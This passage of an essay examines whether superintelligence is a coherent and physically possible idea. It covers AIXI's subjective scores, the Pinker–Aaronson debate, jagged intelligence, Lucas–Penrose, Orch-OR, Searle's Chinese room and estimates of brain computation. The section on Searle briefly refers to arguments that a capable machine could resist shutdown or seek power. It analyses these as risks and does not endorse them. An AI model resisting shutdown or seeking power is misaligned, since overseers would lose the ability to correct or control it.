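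Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that an agent that acts may never recover from a bad choice of weights. For any fixed policy, such as always pressing the left-hand button, they constructed weights that strongly favour an environment with a trap. While the agent follows the policy, this environment behaves exactly as an agent with ordinary weights would expect. The first time the agent does anything else, its reward falls to zero for ever. An agent that follows the policy never finds out whether the trap is real, because following it produces no evidence either way. If AIXI expects a reward of more than 0.01 from pressing the left-hand button, on a scale from 0 to 1, it can be given weights under which it expects less than 0.01 from any other action, so it keeps pressing.

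The same construction can change how agents rank. Under some choices of machine, an ordinary AIXI scores arbitrarily close to the minimum, and any computable policy, even one that always presses the left-hand button, can score arbitrarily close to the maximum. Leike and Hutter conclude that the score is "entirely subjective". The result carries some weight because Hutter invented AIXI.

Ruling out such a perverse machine requires a way to decide which machines are natural. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) considers requiring that the machine have a short interpreter on some standard machine, but finds that this only moves the problem to the choice of the standard machine. Genewein and colleagues, who include both Legg and Hutter, say that they do not use the score literally. The score still shows that the idea of intelligence beyond the human level is consistent, but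 it can't rank two particular agents until people agree on a machine.

### Whether there is one thing to measure

Some critics think that no choice of machine would help, because intelligence is not a single quantity. In 2022 the psychologist Steven Pinker called superintelligence incoherent in a debate with the computer scientist Scott Aaronson. Pinker accepts that IQ tests measure something real in people, so the writer Sarah Constantin asked why that quantity should not make sense well beyond the human maximum. Pinker replied, in Aaronson's *More AI debate between me and Steven Pinker!*, that general intelligence is a statistical summary of the fact that people who do well on one subtest tend to do well on others. He compared this to the pentathlon, where good swimmers also tend to be good fencers. He argued that we learn nothing about how bodies work from this correlation, and that nobody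 can design a superathlete by extrapolating from pentathlon scores.

Pinker compared superintelligence to Superman's powers, which anyone could define and recognise but which correspond to "no single actual phenomenon in the world". He explained that he was not calling the word meaningless. Aaronson replied that he calls a concept coherent if people could recognise an instance of it, so a perpetual motion machine is a coherent concept even though physics forbids it. He said he would recognise a machine as superintelligent if its understanding exceeded the mathematician John von Neumann's by as much as von Neumann's exceeded the average person's. He added that a nineteenth-century sceptic could have ridiculed the idea of one device that sends messages, plays music, keeps a calendar and does difficult sums.

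Aaronson is right about step 1. A pentathlon has a winner even if nothing called athleticism explains the victory, and a machine could likewise outdo people at almost everything through many unrelated mechanisms. The computer example shows only that such scepticism is sometimes wrong. Pinker's claim that no single ingredient can be scaled up to produce all these abilities still matters, but as an objection to steps 4 and 5.

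Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, object to the scale itself. They imagine listing every type of cognitive task, giving each a weight, and combining a machine's results into a single total. Another, about equally plausible set of weights would give a very different total. Leaving out tasks that people are bad at, such as sensing electric fields in water or calculating a hundred digits of pi in their heads, would not make the list neutral, because a dolphin might draw up quite a different list.

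They expect AI to remain "strange intelligence", superhuman at some tasks and worse than people at others that look similar. Researchers often call this jagged intelligence. Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026) features the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell on better ways to measure machine cognition. In The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence*, she explains why jaggedness makes testing difficult. In people, one skill often predicts similar skills, so a short exam can reveal a good deal about a candidate. That is often not true of AI. For example, models that solved school mathematics problems did much worse after researchers at Apple added an irrelevant detail. Exams for people also rely on the candidate not having memorised much of the internet.

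A correct answer may not show that a machine has the ability being tested. Mitchell describes a network that recognised malignant skin lesions very accurately, partly because photographs of malignant lesions more often included a ruler. She recommends the control experiments that psychologists use with babies and animals, who can't explain their answers either. Her evidence shows that a few tests cannot establish that a machine exceeds people in general, but it doesn't rule out a machine that does.

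*Why comparisons between AI and human intelligence miss the point*, a February 2026 article in The Conversation, calls the comparison "a category error". It argues that human intelligence is social and embodied, and that because scientists depend on a shared language, institutions and the work of earlier generations, beating one person at an exam proves little. That is a good reason to compare machines with organisations, as Genewein and colleagues do, but not to stop comparing. The article also claims that AI systems do not cooperate or negotiate, which is hard to reconcile with the agents in Paglieri's simulated conference, who organised a boycott. Riemer and Peter (2026), in *AI is failing humanity's last exam*, dismiss any discussion of superintelligence as science fiction and a distraction from making AI tools relevant to people's lives. That is a judgement about priorities, and one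 could accept it and still think that "superintelligence" has a clear meaning.

The AI researcher François Chollet would instead measure how efficiently a system learns new skills. Chilson and Schwitzgebel describe his complaint that AI research wavers between treating intelligence as success at particular tasks and as the flexibility to cope with unfamiliar ones. If one program needs a million practice games to reach a given strength at chess and another needs a thousand, they have the same skill, but Chollet would count the second as more intelligent. On this measure, a machine could outdo people at many tasks through sheer practice without being more intelligent than they are.

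This changes what is being compared, but it doesn't limit the comparison to the human level. AIXI's prediction method makes the fewest mistakes on average over all computable environments, given the weights it assigns to them, so in theory efficient learning has a limit, and nothing suggests that people have reached it. In practice the two ideas may also converge at the highest levels. A new disease has had no earlier outbreaks, so a machine cannot outdo scientists at investigating it by practising on them.

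### No free lunch

One reader of the Pinker debate brought up the "no free lunch" theorems, according to which, roughly, every method of learning does equally well on average if all possible problems count equally. Suppose an agent has seen the digits 0101010101 and has to guess the next one. Among all possible sequences that begin this way, as many continue with 1 as with 0. An agent that expects 0 because of the pattern is right half the time, and so is an agent that always bets against the pattern. If this average were the right measure of general intelligence, no machine could have more of it than a person, or than anything else.

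The usual reply is that our world is not a uniform sample of problems. Most possible sequences have no pattern, but our world has regularities, such as the sun rising every day and children resembling their parents. In a world drawn at random from all the possibilities, learning from experience would be useless, and people would do no better than worms. In our world, people outdo worms at almost every problem people care about, and the theorems allow for a machine that outdoes people in the same way. They rule out only an agent that is superior across all conceivable problems when every problem is weighted equally.

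The reply has a drawback, however. The theorems show that treating all problems equally would give every agent the same score, so a useful measure has to favour some problems over others, and the choice of weights is open to argument.

### Comparison without a scale

If one agent outscores another on every test, we can rank the two without weighting the tests. Suppose three agents take tests in mathematics, medical diagnosis and negotiation, each marked out of 100. The last two columns combine the marks, first with half the weight on mathematics and then with half on negotiation, with the other two subjects getting a quarter each.

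| Agent | Mathematics | Diagnosis | Negotiation | Total, mathematics counting half | Total, negotiation counting half |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 88 | 60 | 28 | 66 | 51 |
| B | 40 | 60 | 68 | 52 | 59 |
| C | 92 | 64 | 72 | 80 | 75 |

A beats B under the first set of weights and loses to B under the second, and the marks give no basis for deciding which set is right. C comes first under both sets, and would under any positive weights, because its lead over each rival is a sum of positive numbers. Its lead over A, for example, is 4 times the weight of mathematics, plus 4 times the weight of diagnosis, plus 44 times the weight of negotiation.

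One agent is more intelligent than another if it does at least as well on every task in a stated class and better on some. This comparison only requires ranking performance within each task, so scores in diagnosis and negotiation don't need a common unit. "More intelligent than people" therefore has a meaning even if intelligence can't be measured on a single scale.

The class of tasks has to be restricted, though. Leike and Hutter proved that, over all computable environments, no agent exceeds another in this sense. If two agents would ever act differently, one can write an environment that rewards the first agent's choice and punishes the second's, and another that does the reverse. Someone therefore has to choose which tasks count. Genewein and colleagues mention tasks of "current and future human interest" as one possibility. That standard is centred on people, as is the question of whether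 a machine exceeds them.

The comparison is also very strict. A machine that outdid people at 997 tasks out of 1,000 would not exceed them in this sense, and jagged profiles make such cases likely. Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect people to keep some advantages for as long as their minds are built differently from machines. Bostrom's definition allows for this by requiring superiority in "virtually all" domains, but the tasks then still need some weighting, because it matters which three the machine fails. Failing to recognise three brands of tea would be trivial, but if the three were noticing its own mistakes, planning over months and judging whom to trust, people might reasonably refuse to call it superintelligent. "Virtually all" is clear enough when the exceptions are few and unimportant, but otherwise people can honestly disagree about whether a machine qualifies.

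It also gives an order without showing how large the differences are. In the table, C leads A by 14 points under one set of weights and by 24 under the other, so there is no fact about how much better C is overall. Chilson and Schwitzgebel similarly point out that intelligence cannot grow exponentially if there is no scale for it to grow on. Anyone forecasting an intelligence explosion should therefore name what they expect to explode, such as research speed or the number of tasks machines can do.

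### What the working definitions count

Researchers who need a standard mostly choose a group of people for the machine to beat. Genewein and colleagues cite a scheme by Meredith Ringel Morris and others with five levels of AGI. A system at the final level outperforms individual experts in every area, but Genewein and colleagues use "AGI" to mean the level called "Competent AGI". Their own standard for superintelligence is the ten-year contest against tens of thousands of experts. With 20,000 experts, that comes to 200,000 years of human work on one problem.

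Two imaginary machines show how far apart these standards are. One, from the first section, far outperforms every individual expert but not any whole research field. The other outperforms whole research fields in every subject but needs much more practice than people do to learn each one.

| Standard | Far outdoes every expert, but no whole field | Outdoes whole fields, but learns slowly |
|---|---|---|
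| Bostrom's definition | Superintelligent, if "humans" means individuals | Superintelligent |
| Final level of Morris and colleagues | Superintelligent | Superintelligent |
| Bar set by Genewein and colleagues | Not superintelligent | Superintelligent, if it works about ten times as fast as the experts |
| Learning efficiency, after Chollet | Depends on how fast it learns | Not superintelligent |

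Genewein and colleagues count a collective of copies as a single system, so a collective superintelligence of the kind Bostrom describes could also meet their standard, even if each copy in it were no better than a good expert.

Researchers already disagree about existing systems because they use different definitions. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* reports a commentary in Nature by the philosopher Eddy Keming Chen and three colleagues, who argue that today's AI is generally intelligent by reasonable standards. Genewein and colleagues consider current models superhuman in many respects but not yet general enough. Better test results alone would not settle the dispute, because the two sides also disagree about how broad a system's abilities must be to count as general.

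## Whether matter other than brains can do what brains do

Human brains show that at least one arrangement of matter can think at the human level. Step 2 of the six-step argument extends this to other arrangements. Mathematicians, physicists and philosophers have all objected to it, but many of their objections are to something stronger than step 2. People easily run three claims together:

- The brain is a physical system, and its abilities come from how its matter is organised.
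- A Turing machine could simulate what happens in a brain.
- A computer that people could afford to build and run could simulate it too.

The sentence by Hawking and his co-authors is about particles, not digital computers. It requires that the brain be physical and that some other arrangement of particles can do the same work, but that arrangement could be a bus-sized tank of living neurons. The argument that superintelligence will run in a data centre because a computer could simulate a brain requires all three claims. A program might instead work differently from a brain, as chess engines do, but then the existence of brains is not evidence that it will succeed.

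### The brain as a physical system

René Descartes was a dualist, who held that the mind is not physical and acts on the body through the brain. If he was right, a copy of the brain's organisation might lack the part that thinks. The evidence is against him. A few breaths of anaesthetic gas remove consciousness, and a stroke in the left frontal lobe can take away fluent speech while the patient still understands most of what others say. A dualist can reply that damage to a radio also spoils the programme, although the programme comes from elsewhere. But other instruments can detect the radio's signal, whereas no physiologist has found a neuron that fires without an ordinary physical cause. Even if dualism were true, it wouldn't rule out thinking machines, because, as Turing pointed out in 1950, a God who gives souls to children could also give one to a machine.

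Animals suggest that the human brain's particular structure is not the only one that works. Crows make tools and plan ahead with brains of about ten grams that lack the six-layered cortex of mammals. Crow brains are still made of neurons, but electronic machines do arithmetic, play chess and translate without any. The 2014 sentence requires even less, because a brain with more neurons or faster nerve fibres would also be a different arrangement of particles. On that reading, step 2 is about as secure as anything in neuroscience.

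### What a Turing machine can simulate

The Church–Turing thesis, which Alonzo Church and Alan Turing put forward in 1936, is the claim that Turing machines can carry out any algorithm. It does not cover brains, planets or other physical systems. Copeland and Shagrir, in *Physical Computability Theses*, distinguish three claims that do:

- Modest: a Turing machine can compute every function that any physical computing system computes.
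- Bold: a Turing machine can simulate every finite physical system to any chosen accuracy.
- Super-bold: a Turing machine can also answer every question about a system's behaviour, such as whether the solar system will stay stable for ever.

The term "physical Church–Turing thesis" usually refers to the bold claim, which is the one that matters for brains. The modest claim applies to a brain only if the brain is a computer. The super-bold claim is stronger than necessary, since an engineer can reproduce what a brain does without predicting its entire future.

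In *Quantum theory, the Church-Turing principle and the universal quantum computer*, Deutsch (1985) proposed a stricter version, in which a universal computing machine "operating by finite means" can perfectly simulate any physical system that can be realised finitely. "Finite means" roughly means that the machine works in steps that each take at least some minimum time, that only a finite part of it moves in each step, and that a finite rule determines the motion. The simulation is perfect if no experiment on inputs and outputs could distinguish the machine from the original system.

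A Turing machine doesn't satisfy this principle if classical physics is true. A classical system, such as a swinging pendulum, has a continuous range of possible states, but a Turing machine has only countably many possible inputs, so it can't represent every state exactly. Deutsch argued that a universal quantum computer satisfies the principle under known physics. It can perform some tasks faster than a Turing machine, but it can't compute any additional functions on the whole numbers.

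Deutsch regarded the principle as a claim about nature that could turn out to be false. As with the conservation of energy, no single experiment can refute it, but a well-tested theory that contradicted it would. He pointed out that even pocket calculators work only because the laws of physics happen to allow devices that add and multiply, which logic alone doesn't guarantee.

A simulation of a brain does not need to be perfect. A neuron that receives the same stimulus twice fires at slightly different times, because its molecules are always moving. A simulation with errors smaller than this natural variation should think about as well as the brain does. Its activity would soon differ from that of the brain it copied, but the brain's own activity would also have been different if a few molecules had started in other places.

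One of several proposed counterexamples to the bold thesis uses a black hole. No Turing machine can determine, for every program, whether it ever stops. But in some spacetimes that general relativity allows, a computer could run for ever while an observer elsewhere waits only an hour. The computer runs a program and sends a signal if the program stops, so an observer who has received no signal after the hour knows that it never does. Copeland and Shagrir warn that gravity might amplify the signal until it destroyed the receiver, and that the computer might need infinite memory.

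In 1981, Marian Pour-El and Ian Richards showed that the standard wave equation can also lead from computable starting conditions to results that no Turing machine can compute. The philosopher Itamar Pitowsky replied that these starting conditions are so complicated that they would hardly arise naturally.

Random processes are a more realistic problem. Suppose a detector next to a radioactive sample records a 1 for each second in which an atom decays and a 0 for every other second. If the decays are truly random and the record continues forever, the probability that any Turing machine could produce the same sequence is zero. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that this is not computing, because nobody can use a random process to obtain the values of a function they want to compute. If brains do use randomness, machines can too, since engineers can connect such a detector to a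 computer.

Copeland and Shagrir conclude that nobody knows whether any of the three theses is true. That is a fair conclusion about physics as a whole, but step 2 requires only that the bold thesis hold for brains, and there is no sign that a brain contains a rotating black hole or a wave with an uncomputable future.

Snyder-Beattie and Dewey called it a "well-accepted theory" that a Turing machine could simulate whatever goes on in a volume of space. They combined this with the idea that the brain processes information and concluded that intelligence results from physical computation. The possibility of simulation doesn't support that conclusion, because a system that a program can model, such as a river, need not itself compute. Researchers have to study the brain to find out whether it computes. Piccinini (2007) argues in *Computationalism, the Church–Turing Thesis, and the Church–Turing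 Fallacy* that the Church–Turing thesis "does nothing to support computationalism", the view that inner computations explain mental abilities.

Step 2 does not require computationalism if a simulated brain would do the same work as a real one. Although a simulated storm can't water crops, a simulated calculator still gives correct sums. Most intellectual work is like the calculator's, because a proof or a diagnosis is just as useful when it comes from a simulation.

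### The cost of a simulation

Real computers, unlike Turing machines, have limited time and memory. These limits matter most when simulating quantum systems. An ordinary computer may need 2ⁿ numbers to describe *n* particles that each have two basic states. For 50 particles that is about 10¹⁵ numbers, and for 300 it is about 2 × 10⁹⁰, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. A quantum computer could represent those 300 particles with about 300 components.

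If thinking depended on large quantum states of this kind, ordinary computers could simulate a brain only in theory. But neuroscientists mostly describe neurons by voltages, chemical concentrations and connection strengths, and the computation needed to simulate these grows roughly in proportion to the number of connections. Whether simulating a whole brain is practical depends on how much computing a brain does, which step 3 discusses.

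### Gödel's theorem and the mathematician

In 1961 the philosopher John Lucas used Gödel's incompleteness theorem, a result about arithmetic, to argue that no machine can match the human mind. The mathematical physicist Roger Penrose revived the argument in books published in 1989 and 1994.

The theorem concerns formal systems, which consist of axioms and rules of inference so exact that a machine could check every proof. In 1931 Kurt Gödel showed that for any such system F that includes basic arithmetic, one can construct a sentence G(F) that amounts to "F does not prove this sentence". If F proved G(F), F would contradict itself. So if F is consistent, it does not prove G(F), and G(F) is therefore true.

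Lucas's argument then goes as follows:

1. Suppose that a program reproduces everything a certain mathematician can establish about arithmetic. Its results are the theorems of some formal system F.
2. The mathematician reasons consistently, so F is consistent.
3. By Gödel's theorem, F does not prove G(F).
4. The mathematician, having followed Gödel's proof, can see that G(F) is true.
5. So she can establish something that F cannot, and the program does not reproduce all of her reasoning after all.
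6. The same argument works against any other program.

The usual objection is to the fourth step. Gödel's proof shows that G(F) is true *if F is consistent*, and F can prove that conditional too. The mathematician can establish G(F), which F cannot prove, only if she also knows that F is consistent. But F is supposed to be her own reasoning, so she would have to know that it can never lead to a contradiction. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel's Theorem* puts consistency first in its list of objections.

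People don't seem to know that their own reasoning is consistent. Gottlob Frege spent years deriving arithmetic from logical laws that he found evident, until Bertrand Russell wrote to him in 1902 with a contradiction that followed from them. Lucas replied that people withdraw a claim when they find a contradiction, while an inconsistent formal system proves everything, including that 1 = 0. But a programmer can also make a machine withdraw a claim when it finds a contradiction.

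Penrose later put the argument in another form, which Reducing Suffering's *Replies to the Lucas-Penrose Argument* quotes in outline. A mathematician supposes that F captures her reasoning, and considers F′, which is F plus that supposition. She knows that she is sound, meaning that she proves only truths, so if the supposition is true, F′ must be sound too. She can therefore see that G(F′) is true, although F′ cannot prove it, which contradicts the supposition. The doubtful assumption that she knows she is sound is explicit in this version, but the argument still depends on it. The philosopher David Chalmers argued in 1995 that a reasoner who is certain of her own soundness can derive a contradiction from that certainty alone, whether or not she is a machine. If he is right, the contradiction in Penrose's argument doesn't show that she isn't a machine.

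People, like machines, can be unable to assert a particular truth without contradicting themselves. C. H. Whiteley's example is the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this sentence". Everyone except Lucas can consistently assert it, but that doesn't make them cleverer than Lucas.

The theorem supports a weaker conclusion. Paul Benacerraf suggested in 1967 that people might be machines that cannot find out which machines they are. Gödel himself thought that either the mind surpasses every machine or there are arithmetical problems that people can never solve, but he recognised that his theorem alone did not show which. Rucker, in *A Note on the Lucas Argument*, calls Lucas's argument "a thoroughly dead horse". Lucas complained that most of his critics had not read him carefully, but he still gives no reason to believe that people know their own reasoning is consistent.

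### Quantum processes in neurons

Penrose concluded from the Gödel argument that thinking involves something no algorithm can reproduce, and looked for it in physics. Ordinary quantum mechanics was not enough, because a Turing machine can calculate its predictions, however slowly. He proposed that the missing process occurs when a superposition, a state that combines two or more arrangements of a system, collapses into one of them. In his theory gravity causes the collapse after a time of about

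τ = ħ/E

where ħ is the reduced Planck constant and E is the gravitational energy of the difference between the arrangements. Superpositions that involve more displaced mass collapse sooner. Penrose suggested that no algorithm determines the outcome.

Stuart Hameroff, an anaesthetist, proposed that this happens in microtubules. These are hollow tubes about 25 nanometres wide, made of many copies of a protein called tubulin, that stiffen cells and serve as tracks for moving material inside them. In the theory he and Penrose developed, tubulins in many neurons share a superposition, and its collapse produces a moment of consciousness and affects how the neurons fire. Hameroff and Penrose estimated that a collapse after 25 milliseconds would involve about 20 billion tubulins.

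Superpositions are fragile because a system's quantum behaviour leaks into its surroundings when air, water or stray ions interact with it, a process called decoherence. In 2000 Tegmark, later a co-author of the 2014 article, calculated that a superposition of a neuron firing and not firing would last about 10⁻²⁰ seconds in a brain, and one in a microtubule about 10⁻¹³ seconds. Neurons take a thousandth of a second or longer to do anything relevant to thought, so the microtubule superposition would have to last at least ten billion times longer than he calculated.

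Scott Hagan, Hameroff and Jack Tuszynski replied in 2002 that Tegmark had analysed a model nobody held, in which an excitation is in two places along the tube at once. The theory needs only much smaller shifts within each protein. With this and other corrections, his formula gave superpositions lasting 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ seconds. They added that a layer of ions and a gel around the microtubules might make superpositions last a thousand times longer, between 10 and 100 milliseconds. They also pointed out that Tegmark's formula implies that superpositions last longer at higher temperatures, the opposite of what physicists observe.

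The reply weakens Tegmark's calculation but doesn't show that the superpositions last long enough. Even the corrected formula gives at most a tenth of a millisecond. The factor of a thousand depends on protective effects in living cells that Hagan and his colleagues proposed but had not measured.

Later experiments have looked at microtubules directly:

| Researchers | What they did | What they found |
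|---|---|---|
| Aarat Kalra and colleagues, 2023 | Excited microtubules with ultraviolet light and tracked how far the energy travelled | It travelled 6.6 nanometres, further than the standard theory predicts, and two anaesthetics shortened the distance |
| Nathan Babcock and colleagues, 2024 | Compared how much of the ultraviolet light that tubulin absorbs it gives off again, alone and in microtubules | The share rose from about 11 per cent to about 18 per cent, which they attribute to molecules emitting light collectively |
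| Michael Wiest and colleagues, 2024 | Gave rats a drug that stabilises microtubules, then an anaesthetic gas, and timed how long they took to lose the reflex of righting themselves | The rats took 69 seconds longer on average than without the drug |

Collective emission is a quantum effect, and finding it at room temperature counts against the view that cells are too warm for any such effect. But the light is gone within nanoseconds, and 6.6 nanometres is less than the length of a single tubulin unit. The rat experiment suggests that microtubules are involved in anaesthesia. But it didn't measure any quantum state, and ordinary chemistry could explain the delay, because microtubules affect many processes in a neuron, including the transport of materials to its synapses. None of the three experiments detected a superposition that lasts for milliseconds or extends over many neurons.

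Physicists have tested the collapse separately. In some versions of the theory, it shakes charged particles, making them give off faint radiation. Sandro Donadi, Catalina Curceanu and colleagues looked for that radiation with a germanium detector under the Gran Sasso mountain in Italy, and in 2021 they reported too little of it for the simplest version to be true. The test does not rule out versions that predict no radiation, such as the one Penrose favours.

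No experiment in the table provides evidence on whether the collapse is non-computable, and Penrose's main reason for thinking it is is the Gödel argument. Quantum effects might matter in neurons even if that argument fails. In that case, simulating a brain on an ordinary computer would take more computation, perhaps too much to be practical, but a Turing machine could still do it in principle.

Even if Penrose and Hameroff are entirely right, brains are still matter, and new ones form during every pregnancy. Engineers could in principle build structures whose quantum states collapse in the same way, with more tubulin or better protection from decoherence. Quantum mechanics allows building another brain of the same kind, but it forbids copying an unknown quantum state exactly. Nobody could therefore duplicate a particular person's brain down to its superpositions, and whole-brain emulation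 might be impossible.

Genewein and colleagues count AI systems' ability to move from one computer to another, perhaps even while running, as an advantage. A mind that depended on special quantum tissue would lose some of this practical advantage, because it could move only to places that had the tissue. It would also be harder to copy than software.

### The claim that physics is not algorithmic

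In *Consequences of Undecidability in Physics on the Theory of Everything*, the physicists Faizal, Krauss and colleagues (2025) apply Gödel's theorem to the whole universe and argue that no algorithm can describe all of physical reality. If they are right, the physical Church–Turing thesis is false. Castanet's *UBCO study debunks the idea that the universe is a computer simulation* reported that the group had "mathematically proven" that the universe is not a simulation.

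Faizal and colleagues treat a future theory of quantum gravity as a formal system with finitely many axioms, from which space and time follow. Gödel's theorem implies that such a system, if it is consistent, cannot prove some truths, and they suggest that facts about the microscopic states of black holes may be among them. They also cite Alfred Tarski's theorem that such a system cannot define truth for its own sentences. They therefore add a "truth predicate", which marks the unprovable truths as true without any algorithm, and they hold that something in nature corresponds to it. A computer can only run algorithms, so it could never reproduce such a universe.

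Redden (2025), in *Provability vs. Execution*, objects that a system can follow rules without proving everything about itself. He uses the Game of Life, a grid of cells that are each alive or dead. In every round, a live cell survives if two or three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a dead cell comes alive if exactly three are. No algorithm can decide for every starting pattern whether it will ever settle down, but anyone with squared paper can work out each round from the one before. Likewise, a universe could obey computable laws even if some questions about its whole future had no computable answer.

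Redden wrote this as an independent personal project, so it has little authority. But Copeland and Shagrir, both established experts, make the same distinction between simulating a system and deciding every question about it. For example, Faizal and colleagues cite a proof that no algorithm can tell, for every quantum material, whether it has a gap between its lowest energy level and the next. Copeland and Shagrir count this proof against only the super-bold thesis. The proof concerns materials of unlimited size, and a computer could still simulate any finite piece.

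Skeptophilia's *The incomplete algorithm* (2025) quotes a related objection from the physicist Sabine Hossenfelder, who points out that nobody has ever measured a provably uncomputable quantity, and that the known examples all involve some infinity, such as infinitely many atoms. Faizal and colleagues therefore assume what they need to show, since adding a non-algorithmic rule to a theory doesn't show that nature follows one.

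They also misstate a theorem of Gregory Chaitin's. Chaitin showed that a formal system can't prove, of any particular string, that its Kolmogorov complexity exceeds a certain limit. They present him as showing that every sentence whose complexity exceeds some limit is undecidable. But a sentence stating that a certain random million-digit number equals itself is extremely complex, because no short program could write it out, and yet it can be proved in one line.

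Faizal and colleagues rely on Lucas and Penrose for their claim that human understanding reaches truths beyond any algorithm, so their argument has the same problem of consistency. A non-algorithmic universe would be an obstacle to thinking computers only if brains used its non-algorithmic part. Obeying non-algorithmic laws would not be enough for mathematical insight, since stones would obey them too.

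### Searle's room

The philosopher John Searle granted that brains are machines and that people might one day build other machines that think, but he denied that running a program could ever be enough for thought.

In Searle's 1980 thought experiment, someone who knows no Chinese works alone with a rulebook. When notes in Chinese arrive through a slot, the worker looks up the shapes and copies out other shapes, following the rules. Chinese readers take the answers for those of a native speaker, but the worker understands neither the notes nor the answers. A computer running a program also just handles symbols by their shape, so Searle concluded that it doesn't understand anything either.

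Many critics answer that the worker is only part of the system, and that the whole system might understand Chinese. Searle replied that the worker could memorise the rulebook and do everything in their head, and would still not understand a word. The critics can say that the worker would then be running a second mind without knowing it, which sounds absurd but is hard to refute.

The picture of a clerk with a book also understates the work involved. A large language model may perform a trillion arithmetic operations to produce one word. At one operation per second, the clerk would need more than 30,000 years for each word, so intuitions about what such a process would understand may be unreliable.

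Step 2 doesn't require settling this dispute. Searle stipulates that the room's answers are as good as a native speaker's, so he can't also hold that a lack of understanding would make them worse. Bostrom defines superintelligence by performance, so a room that wrote better physics papers than any physicist would meet his definition in physics, whether or not it understood them.

Searle's opponents don't have to believe that machines understand, either. Searle reviewed Bostrom's *Superintelligence* together with a book by the philosopher Luciano Floridi in The New York Review of Books of 9 October 2014. Floridi complained in a letter to the magazine. He agreed that digital systems cannot think or know, but described ordinary devices that "outperform us in ever more tasks, despite being no cleverer than a toaster".

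### Whether a machine without a mind can have aims

In the review, Searle went beyond the question of understanding and said that people need not fear "super intelligent computers intentionally setting out on their own to destroy us" (quoted in *John Searle and the Threat of Artificial Intelligence*, The Hedgehog Review, 2014). His reason was that such machines have "no intelligence, no motivation, no autonomy, and no agency", in a passage reproduced in Hibbard's *Comment on John Searle's "What Your Computer Can't Know"* (2014).

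Searle based this on a distinction between things that exist whatever anyone thinks of them, such as mountains and pains, and things that exist only relative to observers, such as money. He placed computation in the second group. COVE's *John R. Searle, "What Your Computer Can't Know" (2014)* summarises his example of a computer that can add 2 and 2 and print 4, but whose output means nothing without people to interpret it. On this view, a computer's goals also exist only relative to observers.

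A computer's effects do not depend on what people take its symbols to mean. An autopilot would keep an aircraft level even if everyone forgot what its symbols stood for. A guided missile turns when its target ship turns, though it has no wish to hit the ship. Treating the ship as the missile's goal helps an engineer predict its course, and the crew are in the same danger whether or not the missile feels anything.

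"Motive" can therefore mean a conscious desire or a steady tendency to bring about some result by whatever means the situation allows. Searle denied that computers have conscious desires, and he may be right, but the earlier arguments about faulty objectives and resisting shutdown require only the steady tendency. Searle could answer that a person chose the missile's target, so the danger is human malice or carelessness. That is often true, but a very capable machine can still be dangerous if someone carelessly gives it a bad objective.

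Part of his point survives. A machine need not acquire a taste for power or a fear of death just by being intelligent. Evolution gave people those drives, and people tend to imagine a superintelligent machine as an ambitious person who shares them. Anyone who predicts that it would seek power has to show how this follows from the way its builders trained it and what it tends to bring about. His view would also matter to whether it is wrong to switch such a machine off, since if he was right, there would be nobody there to harm.

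## How far brains are from the physical limits of computing

Step 3 of the six-step argument is that brains are far from the physical limits of computing. Testing this requires estimating how much computing a brain does and calculating how much physics allows. The estimate is much less certain than the calculation.

### The computing power of a brain

Carlsmith asked how many FLOP/s would be enough to perform any cognitive task that a brain can perform, given the right software. He is a philosopher by training, so he consulted more than 30 experts. He tried four methods, each of which looks for an amount that is sufficient but may be far more than necessary. In a shorter account of the study, *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes* (2020), he compares the task to studying an old steel bridge to find out how many bricks would do the same job. The resulting number would be enough,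 but a cleverer design might need fewer bricks.

Carlsmith gives most weight to an estimate based on counting the signals between neurons. A brain has about 10¹¹ neurons, joined by 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses. A neuron signals by firing a spike, an electrical pulse that reaches other neurons through the synapses. If each neuron fires between once every ten seconds and once a second, 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ spikes pass through synapses every second. Modelling the effect of each at 1 to 100 FLOP gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. Modelling whether each neuron fires takes up to a million FLOP/s per neuron, which also comes to at most 10¹⁷ FLOP/s for the whole brain. Carlsmith thinks learning probably fits within the same range, and he expects the brain's other signals, such as slower chemical ones, to add little.

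His second method starts with a part of the brain whose work a computer can roughly do and scales up to the whole brain. One image-recognition network needs about 10⁹ FLOP to classify a picture, and people recognise about ten pictures a second, so matching their speed takes 10¹⁰ FLOP/s. In his middle case, the network does the work of 1 per cent of the visual cortex, which has 1 to 10 per cent of the brain's neurons, and it would need 100 times more computation to recognise pictures as well as people do. These inputs, which he calls "very made-up", imply 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ FLOP/s for the whole brain. A similar calculation using networks that predict the retina's output gives 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰ FLOP/s, while an older estimate for the retina by the roboticist Hans Moravec gives 10¹² to 10¹⁵.

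A third method compares how fast brains and supercomputers move information. It suggests 10¹⁶ to 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, but Carlsmith did not check the figures behind it. The fourth method uses the brain's energy supply and appears below with the physics it depends on.

Carlsmith concludes that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is more likely than not to be enough, and puts the chance that a machine would need more than 10²¹ FLOP/s at under 10 per cent. The higher figure is worth considering because one detailed network model of a single neuron, published in 2020, could imply about 10²¹ FLOP/s for the whole brain. He also warns that the experts who agreed to talk to him may have leaned towards low estimates.

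Later work has not narrowed the range much. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (Sharma, 2026), a preprint on how much computing a civilisation's energy could support, uses 10¹⁶ FLOP/s for the brain, with a range from 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁷. The low end counts only spikes crossing synapses, and the high end adds processing inside the neuron's branches and slower chemical changes. Sharma took these figures from earlier reviews, so they do not independently support Carlsmith's.

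In 2020 Fugaku already ran at 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, above the top of Carlsmith's main range. If that range is right, people have already built a machine that does more arithmetic than a brain's work requires. Step 3 still requires showing that matter can be arranged to do far more.

### Speed, memory and the speed of light

A computer works by changing from one state into another that is distinguishable from it. Quantum mechanics sets a minimum time for such a change, which Norman Margolus and Lev Levitin worked out in the 1990s. A system with average energy E above its lowest possible energy needs at least πħ/2E seconds, where ħ, the reduced Planck constant, is about 1.05 × 10⁻³⁴ joule-seconds. It can therefore make at most

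2E/πħ

changes per second. More energy allows more speed.

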